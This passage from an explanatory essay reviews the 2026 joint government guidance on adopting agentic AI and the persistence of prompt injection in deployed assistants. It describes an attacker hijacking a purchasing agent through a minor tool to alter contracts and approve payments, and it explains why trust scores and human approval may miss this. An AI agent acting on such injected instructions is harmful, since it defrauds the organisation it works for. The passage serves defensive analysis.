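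The most cautious official document is the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to sensitive data or critical systems. They say that people should approve actions with serious consequences, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. They also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

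Organisations face no penalty for ignoring the agencies' advice. The agencies don't ask them to show that an agent is robust before they use it, and say that gaps in current evaluations can make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible". They recommend restricting agents because nobody can yet establish how robust they are. Until tests and standards mature, they advise organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to prioritise containment and reversibility over efficiency. The sceptics recommend something similar, but the agencies present it as a way to adopt agents gradually.

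Some of the agencies' advice depends on people or software noticing that something is wrong. They suggest giving agents trust scores and lowering the scores after unusual behaviour. But in their example, an attacker gains control of a purchasing agent through a minor connected tool, then changes contracts and approves payments. The records look legitimate because a trusted agent performed the actions, so its score might not fall. Human approval has a similar weakness if people miss manipulation as often as they did in the experiment by Li and colleagues. The recommendation to have several independent monitors compare agents' reports with system logs is more promising because it doesn't require the user to become suspicious.

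### Whether deployment has waited

Organisations have deployed AI agents without waiting for them to be robust against manipulation. The joint guidance recommends using agents for low-risk tasks, but it also says that they increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, where they support "mission-critical capabilities".

Developers have released products while acknowledging that prompt injection remains a problem. Gavish (2026) writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one solves and then moves on from. Google nevertheless offers Gemini inside Workspace, where customers keep their mail and documents, just as OpenAI kept Atlas on the market. Li and colleagues report that more than 800 million people use platforms such as ChatGPT. That shows how quickly people have accepted AI help,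 but the figure includes those who only ask questions, so it is weak evidence of how many have given an agent access to their mail or money.

Some organizations have urged or imposed restraint. In December 2025 the research firm Gartner advised companies to block AI browsers for now, and conferences such as ICML have banned or limited reviewers' use of AI.

An office would struggle to justify letting an assistant send confidential files or pay invoices when nobody has shown it to be robust and the main evidence in its favour is that nobody has complained. An office that already does this could compare a random sample of past payments with its suppliers' own records, which might reveal false payments that its staff had missed.
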